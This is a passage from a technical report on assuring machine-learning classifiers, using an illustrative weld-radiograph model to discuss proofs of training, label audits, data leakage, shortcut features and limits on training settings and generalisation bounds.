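where $\ell$ is the loss and $V$ is a validation set of $|V|$ items. If the record is true, $M$ should jump between the checkpoint before an item's segment and the one after. Testing 1 percent of the items in each segment, and checking the seed, added 1.3 percent to the computing cost of training. Choi and colleagues tried this on the language model GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion.

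The memorisation check can reveal that a developer skipped data it claimed to use, but not that it added data, because the verifier has no copies of the extra items to test. Repeating the training segment that used those items would expose them, but modest additions to a few segments could go undetected. The method may also need changes for image models, which often train on a small collection many times. In the weld example, which assumes 50 passes for illustration, the classifier would have trained on every film 49 times before the last pass, so the jump might be hard to see.

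The newest scheme of this kind shifts most of the work to the developer. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) present a system in which a program runs alongside the training and records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, in a signed chain that nobody can edit unnoticed. The program also repeats a random 1 percent of the updates as training proceeds, and a verifier later checks the resulting certificate. In tests on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the system made training the largest model take at most 19 percent longer. Unlike the memorisation check, it reliably detected both added and missing data when the amounts were large enough to matter. However, when only 1 percent of updates are repeated, about 300 updates must be false before the chance of catching at least one reaches 95 percent.

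Liu and Sharma's method also assumes that the developer cannot forge or alter the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computer. They disguise the program's code to make this difficult, but they call the assumption an engineering one. An assessor who suspects a capable developer of cheating should probably not rely on this method alone.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) defines a zero-knowledge proof of training as one showing that the developer trained the model correctly on a data set it had committed to. The developer rewrites the calculations as algebraic equations, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if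 those values were false.

Checking such a proof takes seconds at most, but producing it is very slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model, takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. This is about a thousand times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 system that needed about 15 minutes per step to prove the full training of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that rate, the proof for the weld classifier would take 521 days if training took 50,000 steps (an illustrative number). Researchers are also developing such proofs for simpler kinds of model. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) presents the first for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

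Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by having the developer prove the model's test score instead. The developer first commits to the weights, and an auditor then chooses the test inputs. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations they measured took 131 seconds. The proof ties the score to a particular file of weights, which is useful when the auditor cannot have the file, but it provides no evidence about the training data.

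Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think proofs for the largest training runs could be practical within about three years. They would check only random samples of the calculations, which they estimate would add roughly 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights. Nobody has built the system, and the researchers list thirteen unsolved problems.

Zero-knowledge proofs matter most when a developer refuses to disclose its data, so the weld assessors have little use for them if the firm lets them see its films. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer proves that committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later ask for the results of specific calculations. An auditor might ask how many training films show cracks in thick steel without seeing any of the films. But the count would depend on the firm's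 labels, and the proof of training would be valid even if those labels were wrong.

### Attestation by hardware

Some processors can isolate a program so that even the computer's owner cannot read or change it while it runs. The processor also signs a hash of the software loaded at launch, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check this signature, a process called remote attestation. *EnclaveX* (2026) says that attestation reports cover the state of the software at start-up and whether the hardware is genuine. They do not by themselves show what the program loaded afterwards. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an extension in which another key signs all data and code loaded for training. An auditor who receives complete logs can compare them with the signatures.

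The overhead of protected training has fallen, though the available measurements come from different equipment. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that protected training on four graphics processors (GPUs) took 8.7 times as long on average, and nearly 42 times as long for one large language model. Better settings reduced that to about three times. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured an overhead of 10 to 13 percent on eight newer GPUs in one machine. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and did not test whether the protection holds against an attacker. All the overhead came from encrypted traffic between GPUs, so a firm that trains a small classifier on a single GPU might see much less.

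For older GPUs without such protection, *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) combines attestation with sampling. A protected program on the main processor holds the model and repeats a random part of the GPU's calculations to check them.

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip maker. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current products offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks and are usually unsuitable for training the largest models. The participants regarded evidence about training as a topic for future research. They were more optimistic about proving which version of a model is running, which seems feasible with current methods.

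### From the final weights to the plant's computer

Converting the final weights to another format or a lower precision changes the file, so its hash will no longer match the one in the training record. The assessors can run the conversion themselves and compare the result with the file on the plant's computer. If the conversion does not produce the same file each time, they can keep the version they made and have the plant install it. They should also record the hashes of the inference code and its settings, which affect the classifier's answers too. After installation, the plant can recompute all these hashes and compare them with the recorded ones whenever it restarts the system or receives an update. This takes little time and would reveal whether an engineer had copied last year's file.

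### Models with an unknown past

With only 400 defective training films (an illustrative number), the weld firm might do better to start from a network that someone else had trained on ordinary photographs than from random weights. It would download that network and train it further on weld films. Engineers call the downloaded network pre-trained and the further training fine-tuning. (Adelard uses "pre-trained" for any model that finishes learning before deployment.) The assessors could examine every film and repeat every step of the fine-tuning without learning anything about the data used to train the downloaded network.

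A developer could exploit this gap. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer that trains first on a private collection and then on its declared data. If its records begin with the second stage, they look much like those of a firm that honestly downloaded its starting weights.

Jia and colleagues would require a "chain of trust", in which each set of starting weights has its own proof of training, back to a random start. Verifiers can test whether the first weights look random. The chain depends on suppliers keeping and sharing their training records, which some do. The research group EleutherAI published checkpoints and the exact order of the training data for its Pythia models, and Choi and colleagues used them in their experiments. A firm that expects a strict review could choose a starting model partly because its records are available.

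Even if nobody can verify the original training, assessors can still establish that fine-tuning a particular file, identified by its hash, on the recorded films and settings produced the installed classifier. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that nothing built on unverifiable training can be verified. However, assessors cannot claim that the films account for everything the classifier does. If it reacts strangely to some feature of an image, the cause could lie in photographs from the original training that neither the assessors nor the firm has seen.

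The unknown data could also undermine the test results. Suppose the downloaded network had trained on a public collection of weld radiographs, and the firm took some of its test films from the same collection. The classifier would do better on those films than on new ones, and the assessors could not tell this from the firm's records. They can prevent the problem by testing on films taken after the supplier published the network. They could also ask the firm to train a second classifier from random weights. If it found nearly as many defects as the first, the firm could install it and have a complete record of its training data. It would probably miss more defects, though, because the firm has so few defective films to train it on.

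## Reviewing the training data

Once the assessors know which films the weld firm used for training, they can ask whether those films were good enough. Adelard proposes three principles for judging a data set, adapted from the way engineers justify safety claims based on operating experience. Relevance means the data suits the intended use. Integrity means people can trust the data, because the labels are right, nothing important is missing and nobody has tampered with it. The third principle, sufficiency and completeness, means there is enough data for training and testing, and it covers the conditions in which the model will be used.

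Adelard expects every real data set to fall short somewhere, and wants more research on how to apply the principles to machine learning. Its list leaves out two faults that have misled many developers. One is leakage, in which information about the test films reaches the model before the test. The other is a shortcut, a feature that happens to predict the label, such as the hospital name in Adelard's example of a radiogram model. Both fit under the three principles, but a reviewer has to look for each separately.

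| Principle | What to check in the weld data | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Whether the films resemble the plant's, and whether anything besides the weld predicts the label | Most defective films come from one workshop. |
| Integrity | Whether the labels are right, and whether the test films are separate from the training films | Films of the same weld are in both sets. |
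| Sufficiency and completeness | Whether there are enough defects of each type in each condition | One film shows a crack in the thickest steel. |

### Comparing the data with the operating domain

The operating domain comes first because it determines which films the later checks should concentrate on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA requires applicants to define the domain but gives no further guidance on how to do so. The paper proposes a standard table for the definition. When tried on an aircraft collision avoidance system, the table produced a more detailed definition than others for the same use. Competent teams can therefore describe one domain at different levels of detail, so how complete the same data looks depends on which description the reviewer uses.

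Suppose the weld firm lists five wall thicknesses, four types of defect, three kinds of film and three exposures. That makes $5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 = 180$ combinations, so the 400 defective training films average 2.2 per combination. If the films fell into the combinations at random, the probability that a given combination had no films would be $(1 - 1/180)^{400}$, or about 11 percent, and about 19 of the 180 would be empty. Real defects tend to cluster, so probably more would be empty. If the firm also recorded whether someone had ground the weld smooth, the number of combinations would double and the average would fall to 1.1.

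The average does not show which combinations are missing, so the reviewer should ask for a count of the films in every combination. Welding engineers can then say which empty combinations occur in practice and which of those would be dangerous. For the ones that matter, the firm can collect more films, make test welds with deliberate defects, or narrow the operating domain and have a person read the films outside it. The firm might also argue that the kind of film and the exposure hardly change how a crack looks. That would leave 20 combinations of thickness and defect type, with 20 films each on average, but the firm should support the argument with evidence.

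The reviewer also needs to know how common each condition is in the plant to judge whether the data are representative. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports on MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives. The team judged one data set, of 75,836 recordings of air traffic radio, unrepresentative because women were speaking in 25 percent of the recordings but make up only 4.9 percent of the world's pilots, controllers and maintenance technicians.

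Dividing the recordings by role showed that the overall figure had combined a good match with a poor one. Women made 5.6 percent of the pilot recordings, close to their share of the profession, but about half of the controller recordings, compared with roughly 20 percent of the profession. The team could not judge whether the mix of accents was representative, because it found no figures on the accents of pilots and controllers. It could still search for under-represented combinations without such figures, and this search pointed to women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents.

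An exact match with real proportions is not always desirable. Adelard notes that it leaves few examples of unusual events, and suggests adding more examples of situations where failure would be most hazardous. The illustrative weld data has the same share of defects as the plant's production, 2 percent, so the firm has only 400 of them. A reviewer should not object if the firm collected extra films of cracks, provided that it recorded the change and accounted for it when interpreting the test results.

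### What tools can say about completeness

The MLEAP team also investigated whether software could do some of this work, reviewing more than 80 publications and tools and testing the most promising. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues conclude in *MLEAP Final report* that almost no tools exist specifically for assessing completeness or representativeness, and that no method was good enough to use alone. Developers have to infer these properties from more general measurements, and experts have to interpret the results.

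In the trials on photographs of damaged aircraft, the team had 3,659 training images of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. It first used principal component analysis, which reduces each image to a few numbers so that the whole collection can be plotted. Some of the lightning images formed a tight cluster, and the rest were thinly scattered. The team could not tell whether the images covered a narrow range of cases poorly or a wide range thinly.

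Another method, neuron coverage, records which units of the network the images activate. Its results suggested that the model had learned a robust representation of lightning strikes, and the team took this as a hint that the data was fairly representative. But the test used only three images. The two methods gave conflicting evidence, and a reviewer would have learned more from the size of the training set, which was 28 images.

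EASA's full report on the project describes data quality management as having "a low degree of maturity". It recommends combining several methods, some before training and some after. It also suggests that regulators could begin by asking developers to document how they ensured completeness and why they chose that approach, and experts would then judge the explanation. This is sensible, so a reviewer of the weld data should give more weight to the table of counts than to any tool's completeness score.

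### Auditing the labels

A reviewer can check labels by having an experienced radiographer reread a random sample of films. Suppose a fraction $p$ of all the labels is wrong and the reviewer checks $n$ of them. The chance of finding no errors is about $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the largest $p$ that would still produce a clean sample 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

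The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. A clean sample of 300 labels gives a bound of just under 1 percent.

An overall label error rate of 1 percent gives little reassurance about the weld data. In the illustrative set of 20,000 training films, it would mean 200 wrong labels. If all of them were defects that inspectors had marked as sound, the data would contain 600 real defects, a third of them labelled sound. A random sample of 300 films would include only about six labelled defective. Even if all six labels were correct, the error rate among the defect labels could be as high as 39 percent.

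The reviewer should therefore ask for separate samples of the two labels. Suppose the radiographer rereads all 400 films labelled defective and a random 3,000 of the 19,600 labelled sound, again with illustrative numbers, and finds no errors. The defect labels are then as good as the radiographer's judgement. The upper bound on the error rate among the films labelled sound is 0.1 percent, which still allows about 20 missed defects. The exact figure is 18, because the radiographer has read a sizeable share of the films. At two minutes a film, this takes about 113 hours. To rule out more than five missed defects, the radiographer would have to read about 7,700 of the films labelled sound and find no errors, which would take about 257 hours.

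If the radiographer finds one missed defect among the 3,000, the bound rises to about 30. The reviewer should then find out who labelled that film and check that person's other labels, because an inspector who missed one defect may have missed others like it.

These bounds assume that the radiographer notices every wrong label in the sample. The plant could test this by secretly adding 50 films with known defects and labelling them sound. If the radiographer caught 40 of them (80 percent), the bound of 20 missed defects would become about 24 (all figures are illustrative). A second reader also cannot see a crack that the film does not show, so the reviewer should ask for some other evidence, such as ultrasonic tests or a few welds cut open for inspection.

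Medical researchers have met the same problem. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs et al., 2020) reviewed models that used chest X-rays and CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. It examined 61 of 2,212 papers in detail. Of the 32 that used private data, 23 took their diagnoses from laboratory tests, and the reviewers considered those labels sound. They found a high or unclear risk of bias in the other nine, in some cases because the researchers had diagnosed patients from the same images the model would read.

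### Letting a model choose which labels to check

Reviewers can find wrong labels faster by starting with items whose labels differ from a model's predictions. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They obtained predictions for each item from a model that had not trained on it. From these predictions they estimated how often items in each true category carried each wrong label, which gave an expected number of errors. They then flagged that many items, starting with those for which the model's probability for another label most exceeded its probability for the given one.

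Paid workers recruited online checked the flagged items, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. Five workers reviewed each item, and Northcutt and colleagues counted an error if fewer than three agreed with the existing label. On average, 51 percent of the flagged labels were wrong. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent across the collections, and ranged from 0.15 percent for one of handwritten digits to 10 percent for one of quick sketches. Northcutt and colleagues found that 2,916 of the 50,000 labels they examined in the image collection ImageNet were wrong.

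These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the items that the method did not flag. The weld reviewer should therefore use the model to find individual errors for the firm to correct, and also check a random sample to put an upper bound on how many errors could remain.

The method depends on using a model that was not trained on the films it checks. The MLEAP team tried an off-the-shelf tool based on the same approach, and all three labels it flagged were correct. The team had run the tool on images used to develop the model and had no time to retrain, so they discounted the result. For the weld data, the firm could divide its films into five groups and train five models, each on four of the groups, to check the films in the fifth. If one full training run takes ten hours (an illustrative figure), training all five models would take about 40 hours.

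Mistakes that all the inspectors make are harder to find in this way. If they all overlooked the same faint type of defect, a model trained on their labels would learn to classify welds with that defect as sound, and its predictions would match the wrong labels. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger models were especially prone to reproduce systematic labelling errors. Reviewers therefore have another reason to cut open a few welds and check for defects the inspectors missed.

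When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in ImageNet and another image collection, the models kept the same ranking, although a moderately higher share of wrong labels would have changed it. A small number of errors can do more harm when one category is rare. To use illustrative numbers again, suppose the weld classifier finds 95 of the 100 labelled defects in a test set of 5,000 films, but both it and the inspectors miss another five. Its real detection rate is 95 out of 105, or about 90 percent. Rereading all the test films would take about 167 hours, and the firm should probably do that before it spends more time on the training labels.

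### Looking for leakage

Even with correct labels, test results are unreliable if the training data reveals the test answers, a problem called leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected 22 earlier reviews from 17 scientific fields. All of them reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers. This count is a minimum, since most of the earlier reviewers read only the papers and not the code. It also does not show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reviews that had found errors rather than sampling research at random.

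They distinguish eight types of leakage, which fall into three groups:

- Poor separation. Researchers had no separate test set, left duplicates in both sets, or used the test data when preparing the training data or choosing the model's inputs.
- Inputs that the model should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for it.
- A test set unlike the cases that matter. The test data may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or leave out difficult cases, as in a study of autism that excluded borderline diagnoses.

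Kapoor and Narayanan then tested how much leakage matters in research that predicts civil wars. They found 124 papers, of which 12 made such predictions, used a separate test set and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the only four that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. Correcting the leakage eliminated the advantage in three papers and shrank it in the fourth from 0.14 to 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. All four had appeared in leading journals. The outside review of data and code overturned the main finding, which is stronger evidence for such reviews than a count of errors.

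For the weld data, comparing hashes will find exact copies but not two scans of the same film. The MLEAP team's images of dents, for example, contained no exact duplicates, but the tool found 143 near-duplicates among the 3,659 training images. The reviewer should therefore also search for films that look alike, and then use the weld numbers to find related films that do not look alike.

Suppose the firm took two films of every weld and divided its 25,000 films between the training and test sets at random. Each test film would have about an 80 percent chance of having its partner in the training set. Around 80 of the 100 defective test films would therefore show a weld that the model had trained on, and only about 20 would show a new one. These numbers are again illustrative.

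The reviewer should also read the code that prepares the films and check what it does before the split. A firm with few defects might copy the defective films several times to balance the data. If it does this before dividing the films, copies of the same film will end up in both the training and test sets. Calculations that use the whole collection can also let the test data influence training. According to *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition*, some studies of brain images may have made this mistake by condensing all their data before splitting it.

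If any of these checks fails, the firm should divide the films again, keeping all the films of each weld together, and retrain. The fall in the detection rate shows roughly how much the leakage had inflated it. The firm could also train on older films and test on newer ones, which is closer to how the plant will use the classifier. As a further check, it could run the classifier alongside the plant's radiographers for a few months without acting on its output. Kapoor and Narayanan note that such limited trials are often recommended for engineering products, though they do not suit scientific claims.

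Kapoor and Narayanan also offer a form with 21 questions that require researchers to argue in detail that their results are free of leakage. The form would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers, but they warn that wrong answers could give false assurance. Researchers still struggle with leakage. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, describes it as a recurring reason why apparent breakthroughs fail on new patients.

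### Looking for shortcuts

A model can pass a test on X-rays entirely separate from its training data and still rely on the wrong feature. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated this in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* by training models in the same way as several published ones. Their first data set combined 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered mainly from scientific publications, with 112,120 X-rays of other patients from one American hospital. A model could therefore predict the diagnosis from any feature that distinguished the two sources.

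The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spanish hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations, but found that simpler models generalised no better and that the gap remained when they counted only the Spanish patients in whose X-rays a radiologist saw signs of the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues mapped which parts of each image most affected the models' answers. The maps often highlighted the small letters that mark the left or right side of the patient, whose style differed between the sources. They then swapped the letters between the X-rays of a COVID-19 patient and another patient, and the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 for the second patient rose about a million-fold. As a control, they swapped 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size, and these swaps generally had much less effect.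 The experiment is convincing because it changed only the suspected shortcut.

They had expected fewer shortcuts in a second data set, in which all the images came from one region of Spain, but models trained on it also did much worse elsewhere. Testing in a new hospital can also miss a shortcut if the shortcut works there. For example, the position of the patient's body differed between the COVID-19 images and the others in both data sets. Later work by Pedrosa and colleagues, cited in *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, also found that COVID-19 models scored well within a data set and significantly worse across data sets.

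Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes an aircraft-detection network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images showed the Robinson R66, whose rotor stands on a pylon shaped much like the cone.

Reviewers can look for some shortcuts before they touch the model, by comparing the share of defects across everything the firm recorded, such as the workshop, scanner, date and inspector. Suppose a repair workshop supplied 1,000 of the training films and 300 of the 400 defects. Its films are defective 30 percent of the time, compared with about 0.5 percent elsewhere. A model that learned only to recognise this workshop's films and flagged them all would find 75 percent of the defects, with false alarms on fewer than 4 percent of the sound films. If the test films had the same origins, it would score about as well on them. It would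 also miss every defect from anywhere else. (These numbers are illustrative.)

To check for revealing features that nobody recorded, the reviewer can black out the weld in every film and train a new model on the background. If that model still separates defective films from sound ones, something in the background reveals the label. For example, inspectors may have circled suspected defects in wax pencil before scanning the films. Testing the classifier on films from a second workshop might not reveal this problem, because those films might have the same circles. In the plant, the classifier would receive new films before anyone had marked them.

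This check shows that a shortcut is available, but the firm's classifier may not use it. The reviewer can test this by erasing the circles, or adding them to films of sound welds, and seeing whether the classifier's output changes. If it does, the firm should remove the marks from the training films, or collect unmarked films, and retrain.

### Judging borrowed and synthetic data

With so few defects, the weld firm will be tempted to look for more films elsewhere. Adelard compares three sources. Real data from the intended use gives the most confidence that it is representative, but it rarely includes faults and other abnormal events. Commercial and open collections are larger and more varied, but their mix of cases will differ from the plant's and their origins may be unknown. Simulated images are plentiful, but even detailed ones simplify reality, and nobody understands well how small differences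 in the data affect the model. Adelard therefore sees simulation mainly as a way to fill known gaps, and doubts that anyone could build enough confidence in a model trained only on simulated data.

Roberts and colleagues found serious problems with borrowed data. More than half of the 61 COVID-19 papers used public image collections. Anyone could contribute to some of these, so nobody could be sure that the patients had the disease. Some researchers compared adults who had COVID-19 with children who did not, so a model could succeed by telling children from adults. One team reported a test on outside data without realising that the outside collection included both of the collections used for training.

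Roberts and colleagues judged that 54 of the 61 papers had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and that none of the models was fit for clinical use. Researchers rushed to produce these models during the first months of the pandemic, so the failure rate is probably not typical of products that developers prepare for a regulator. The individual mistakes would still be easy to repeat.

If the weld firm made up a shortage of crack films by adding 1,000 from another company (an illustrative number) but no sound films, most of its defective films would come from that company's scanner. The classifier could then learn to recognise the scanner, as DeGrave and colleagues' models learned to recognise the source of an X-ray. The firm should therefore borrow sound films from the same company too. If it uses software to draw cracks onto films, it should also run some sound films through the software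 without adding a crack, so that traces of the editing appear in both sound and defective films.

Altered copies of real films may also make a dataset look more complete than it is. The MLEAP team generated 20 altered versions of each lightning-strike example. A plot of the enlarged collection suggested much better coverage, but a separate measurement suggested that the new images added little information. Making five altered versions of each dent image changed the pattern of that data and may have made it less representative. A reviewer of the weld data should therefore count original welds, not images, to judge whether there is enough data. Altered copies should stay on the same side of the split as their original, and the final test should use only real films.

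### What a clean review supports

If the assessors find nothing wrong, they can report which faults are absent, and within what limits, specifically enough for another reviewer to check. With the illustrative numbers above, they might say that a second reading confirmed every defect label, that with 95 percent confidence at most about 20 of the sound labels are wrong, and that no weld appears in both the training and the test set. They might add that none of the recorded features predicts the label much better than chance, and list the combinations of thickness and defect type for which the firm has fewer than ten films.

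Several such statements are less certain together than each is alone. If the report gives ten bounds at 95 percent confidence, the assessors can guarantee only 50 percent confidence that all ten hold, because the ten 5 percent risks could add up. For 95 percent confidence in the whole set, they would need 99.5 percent for each bound. The bound on missed defects among the films labelled sound would then rise from about 20 to about 35.

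None of these statements establishes that the classifier will flag the next cracked weld, because good data does not guarantee a good model and some faults cannot be detected from the data. The published reviews also do not show how many faults reviewers miss, because someone would have to plant known errors first to measure that.

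## Reviewing the architecture and training settings

A classifier trained on good films will still be poor if the network never receives enough detail to distinguish a pore from a speck of dust, or if its training favours clearing every weld. A reviewer can look for such faults in the architecture and the training settings. Some properties of the architecture hold whatever the weights are, and a reviewer can identify them by imagining every weight replaced with a random number. The weld classifier would still receive 512 by 512 pixels and produce a single score, but it would flag films more or less at random, because whether it flags cracks depends on training.

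### What the architecture fixes for any weights

Input resolution is the easiest of these properties to check. In the weld example, where all numbers are illustrative, reducing a 400 mm film to 512 pixels a side makes each pixel about 0.78 mm wide, compared with 0.1 mm in the original scan. A gas pore 0.5 mm across covers about 20 pixels in the original scan but less than a third of a pixel in the reduced image.

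If the software shrinks the scan by averaging neighbouring pixels, the pore keeps at most 32 percent of its contrast, and only about 8 percent if it falls where four pixels of the smaller scan meet. If the software instead keeps one original pixel from each block and discards the rest, about two in three such pores disappear, and training cannot recover them.

The reviewer can work all this out without running the model. A very dark small pore might still leave a slightly darker pixel, so this doesn't prove that the classifier will miss every small pore. But a larger, fainter pore could produce the same pixel, so the classifier could not reliably tell the two apart. Radiographers often place a row of thin wires beside a weld to show how much detail the film records, so the reviewer can also check which wires are still visible in the reduced image. A long wire is easier to see than a round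 pore of the same width, so a pore may be lost even when a wire of that width is visible.

The firm could avoid the problem by cutting each scan into 64 tiles at full resolution. But each tile would cover only 51 mm of film, so the classifier would receive a 60 mm crack in pieces.

A network's internal layers can also limit its field of view. Many image networks begin with convolutional layers, in which each unit receives only a small patch of the previous layer. After ten layers with 3 by 3 patches, a unit depends on 21 by 21 pixels of the input, or about 16 mm of the reduced film (again an illustrative design). If the network then takes the highest score from any patch, it cannot apply a rule such as "reject a row of pores longer than 25 mm", because no unit receives the whole row. Later layers that combine the patches would remove this limit, so the reviewer has to follow the connections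 to the output.

For models that read measurements over time, the corresponding limit is memory length. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks from the avionics company Collins Aerospace that estimate a mechanical component's remaining life from a fixed window of sensor readings. A shock before the window can affect the estimate only if its effects show up in readings within the window.

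The architecture also determines which outputs are possible. The weld classifier gives every image a single score, even a blank film. That score can't indicate where a defect is, what type it is, or that the image is not a weld film.

Engineers can also use the architecture to build in useful rules. Turning a film by 180 degrees does not change whether the weld is sound, so the firm could average the classifier's scores for the two orientations. The average is then the same for either orientation, whatever the weights. Engineers can also build in a monotonic relation, in which raising an input never lowers the output, by making all weights between units non-negative and using units that never respond less to a larger input. Collins checked relations of this kind after training, near individual data points and for shifts of 5 to 20 percent. A built-in rule applies to every input, but it does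 harm if it is wrong, so the reviewer should ask a bearing specialist whether the relation always holds.

### How training settings go wrong

The loss function determines how much a missed defect counts against a false alarm. A common choice for a classifier with two answers is cross-entropy, here with an extra factor $c$ for defective films:

$$\ell = -c\,y\ln f - (1-y)\ln(1-f)$$

As before, $y$ is 1 for a defective film and 0 for a sound one, and $f$ is the model's score. Suppose that a share $p$ of the films with a certain appearance are defective. Their average loss is smallest when

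$$f = \frac{cp}{cp + 1 - p}$$

If the classifier flags scores above 0.5, a well-trained model therefore flags a film when $p$ is greater than $1/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, it would clear a film with a 40 percent chance of being defective. If the firm regards a missed defect as 49 times as bad as a false alarm (an illustrative figure), the model should flag any film with more than a 2 percent chance of being defective. The firm can achieve this by setting $c$ to 49, or by leaving $c$ at 1 and flagging scores above 0.02. So the reviewer needs both the loss function, which is in the training code, and the threshold, which is in the inference code.

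Class balancing can distort this calculation. When defective films are rare, engineers often use each one more frequently during training. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) point out in their report for NASA, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, that a balanced data set is by definition biased if the real classes are unequal, but that this bias helps stop a model from wrongly choosing the common class. In the illustrative weld data, using each of the 400 defective films 49 times as often has the same effect on the average loss as setting $c$ to 49. A firm that did both would have a combined factor of 2,401, and its classifier would tend to flag any film with more than a 0.04 percent chance of a defect. Each setting looks reasonable alone, so the reviewer has to multiply them. The false alarms on the validation images should also reveal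 the mistake.

Data augmentation, which alters training images by turning, brightening or cropping them, can make a correct label wrong. Suppose each random crop keeps 80 percent of a film's width and height. A small pore that is equally likely to be anywhere on the film falls outside the crop 36 percent of the time, but the training program still labels the crop defective. The configuration file records the crop size, but reviewers can check for wrong labels more directly by saving a few hundred images exactly as they enter training and asking a radiographer to read them.

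The stopping rule determines which checkpoint becomes the final model. A model trained too long may fit the peculiarities of its training films, so engineers often keep the checkpoint that does best on the validation images. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure for the weld firm, because a model that cleared every film would be 98 percent accurate. The detection rate would be better but noisy. If the firm set aside, say, 2,000 validation images, only about 40 would be defective, and each would change the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points. Picking the best of, say, 50 checkpoints could then be largely a matter of luck. The reviewer should ask for the training curves and a dated statement of the rule. If the firm kept a different checkpoint from the one the rule selects, somebody used another criterion, possibly the test results.

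Repeated use of the test set inflates the final score even if nobody trains on it. Suppose 20 candidate classifiers each detect 90 percent of defects in the long run. On 100 defective test films, each has the 5.8 percent chance calculated earlier of finding 95 or more. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be $1 - 0.942^{20}$, or about 70 percent. Real candidates tend to miss the same films, which makes the effect smaller. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but only under careful control, because otherwise the guarantees about new data may not hold. The reviewer can count the evaluations if the firm logged them all, and otherwise can search the experiment records and internal presentations for test scores of abandoned models.

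### What generalisation bounds are worth

EASA calls the limit it wants on the gap between measured and future performance a generalisation bound, and gives an example that depends on the complexity of the architecture. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{train}}| < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2N/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $E_{\text{train}}$ is the error rate on the $N$ training images, $E_{\text{new}}$ is the expected error rate on new ones, and $d$ is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of images that the architecture could label in every possible way, given suitable weights.

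Such a bound would be ideal for a reviewer, who could calculate it from the architecture and the training result, but the VC dimension of a network generally grows with the number of weights. In the weld example, a checkpoint of 100 megabytes could hold 25 million weights, or 1,250 for every training film (illustrative numbers). If $d$ were also 25 million, the formula would not apply, because $\ln(2N/d)$ would be negative. Even if $d$ were only 20,000, the number of films, the right-hand side would be about 0.83. A classifier with no errors in training could then be wrong on as many as 83 percent of new films, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. To bring the difference below 5 percentage points with $d$ at 25 million, the firm would need about 89 billion films.

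The bound is weak because it has to cover every set of weights the architecture allows, including those that only memorise the training labels. It doesn't show whether this classifier has memorised them. Large networks often do well on new data even when their bounds are useless, so a useless bound is not evidence against a model either. EASA mentions that simplifying a trained model can produce stronger bounds, and expects that sharper ones may become usable.

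Held-out test data gives a much better result. If a model is fixed before anyone tests it, and the $n$ test images are independent draws from the conditions of use, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$P\big(|E_{\text{new}} - E_{\text{test}}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

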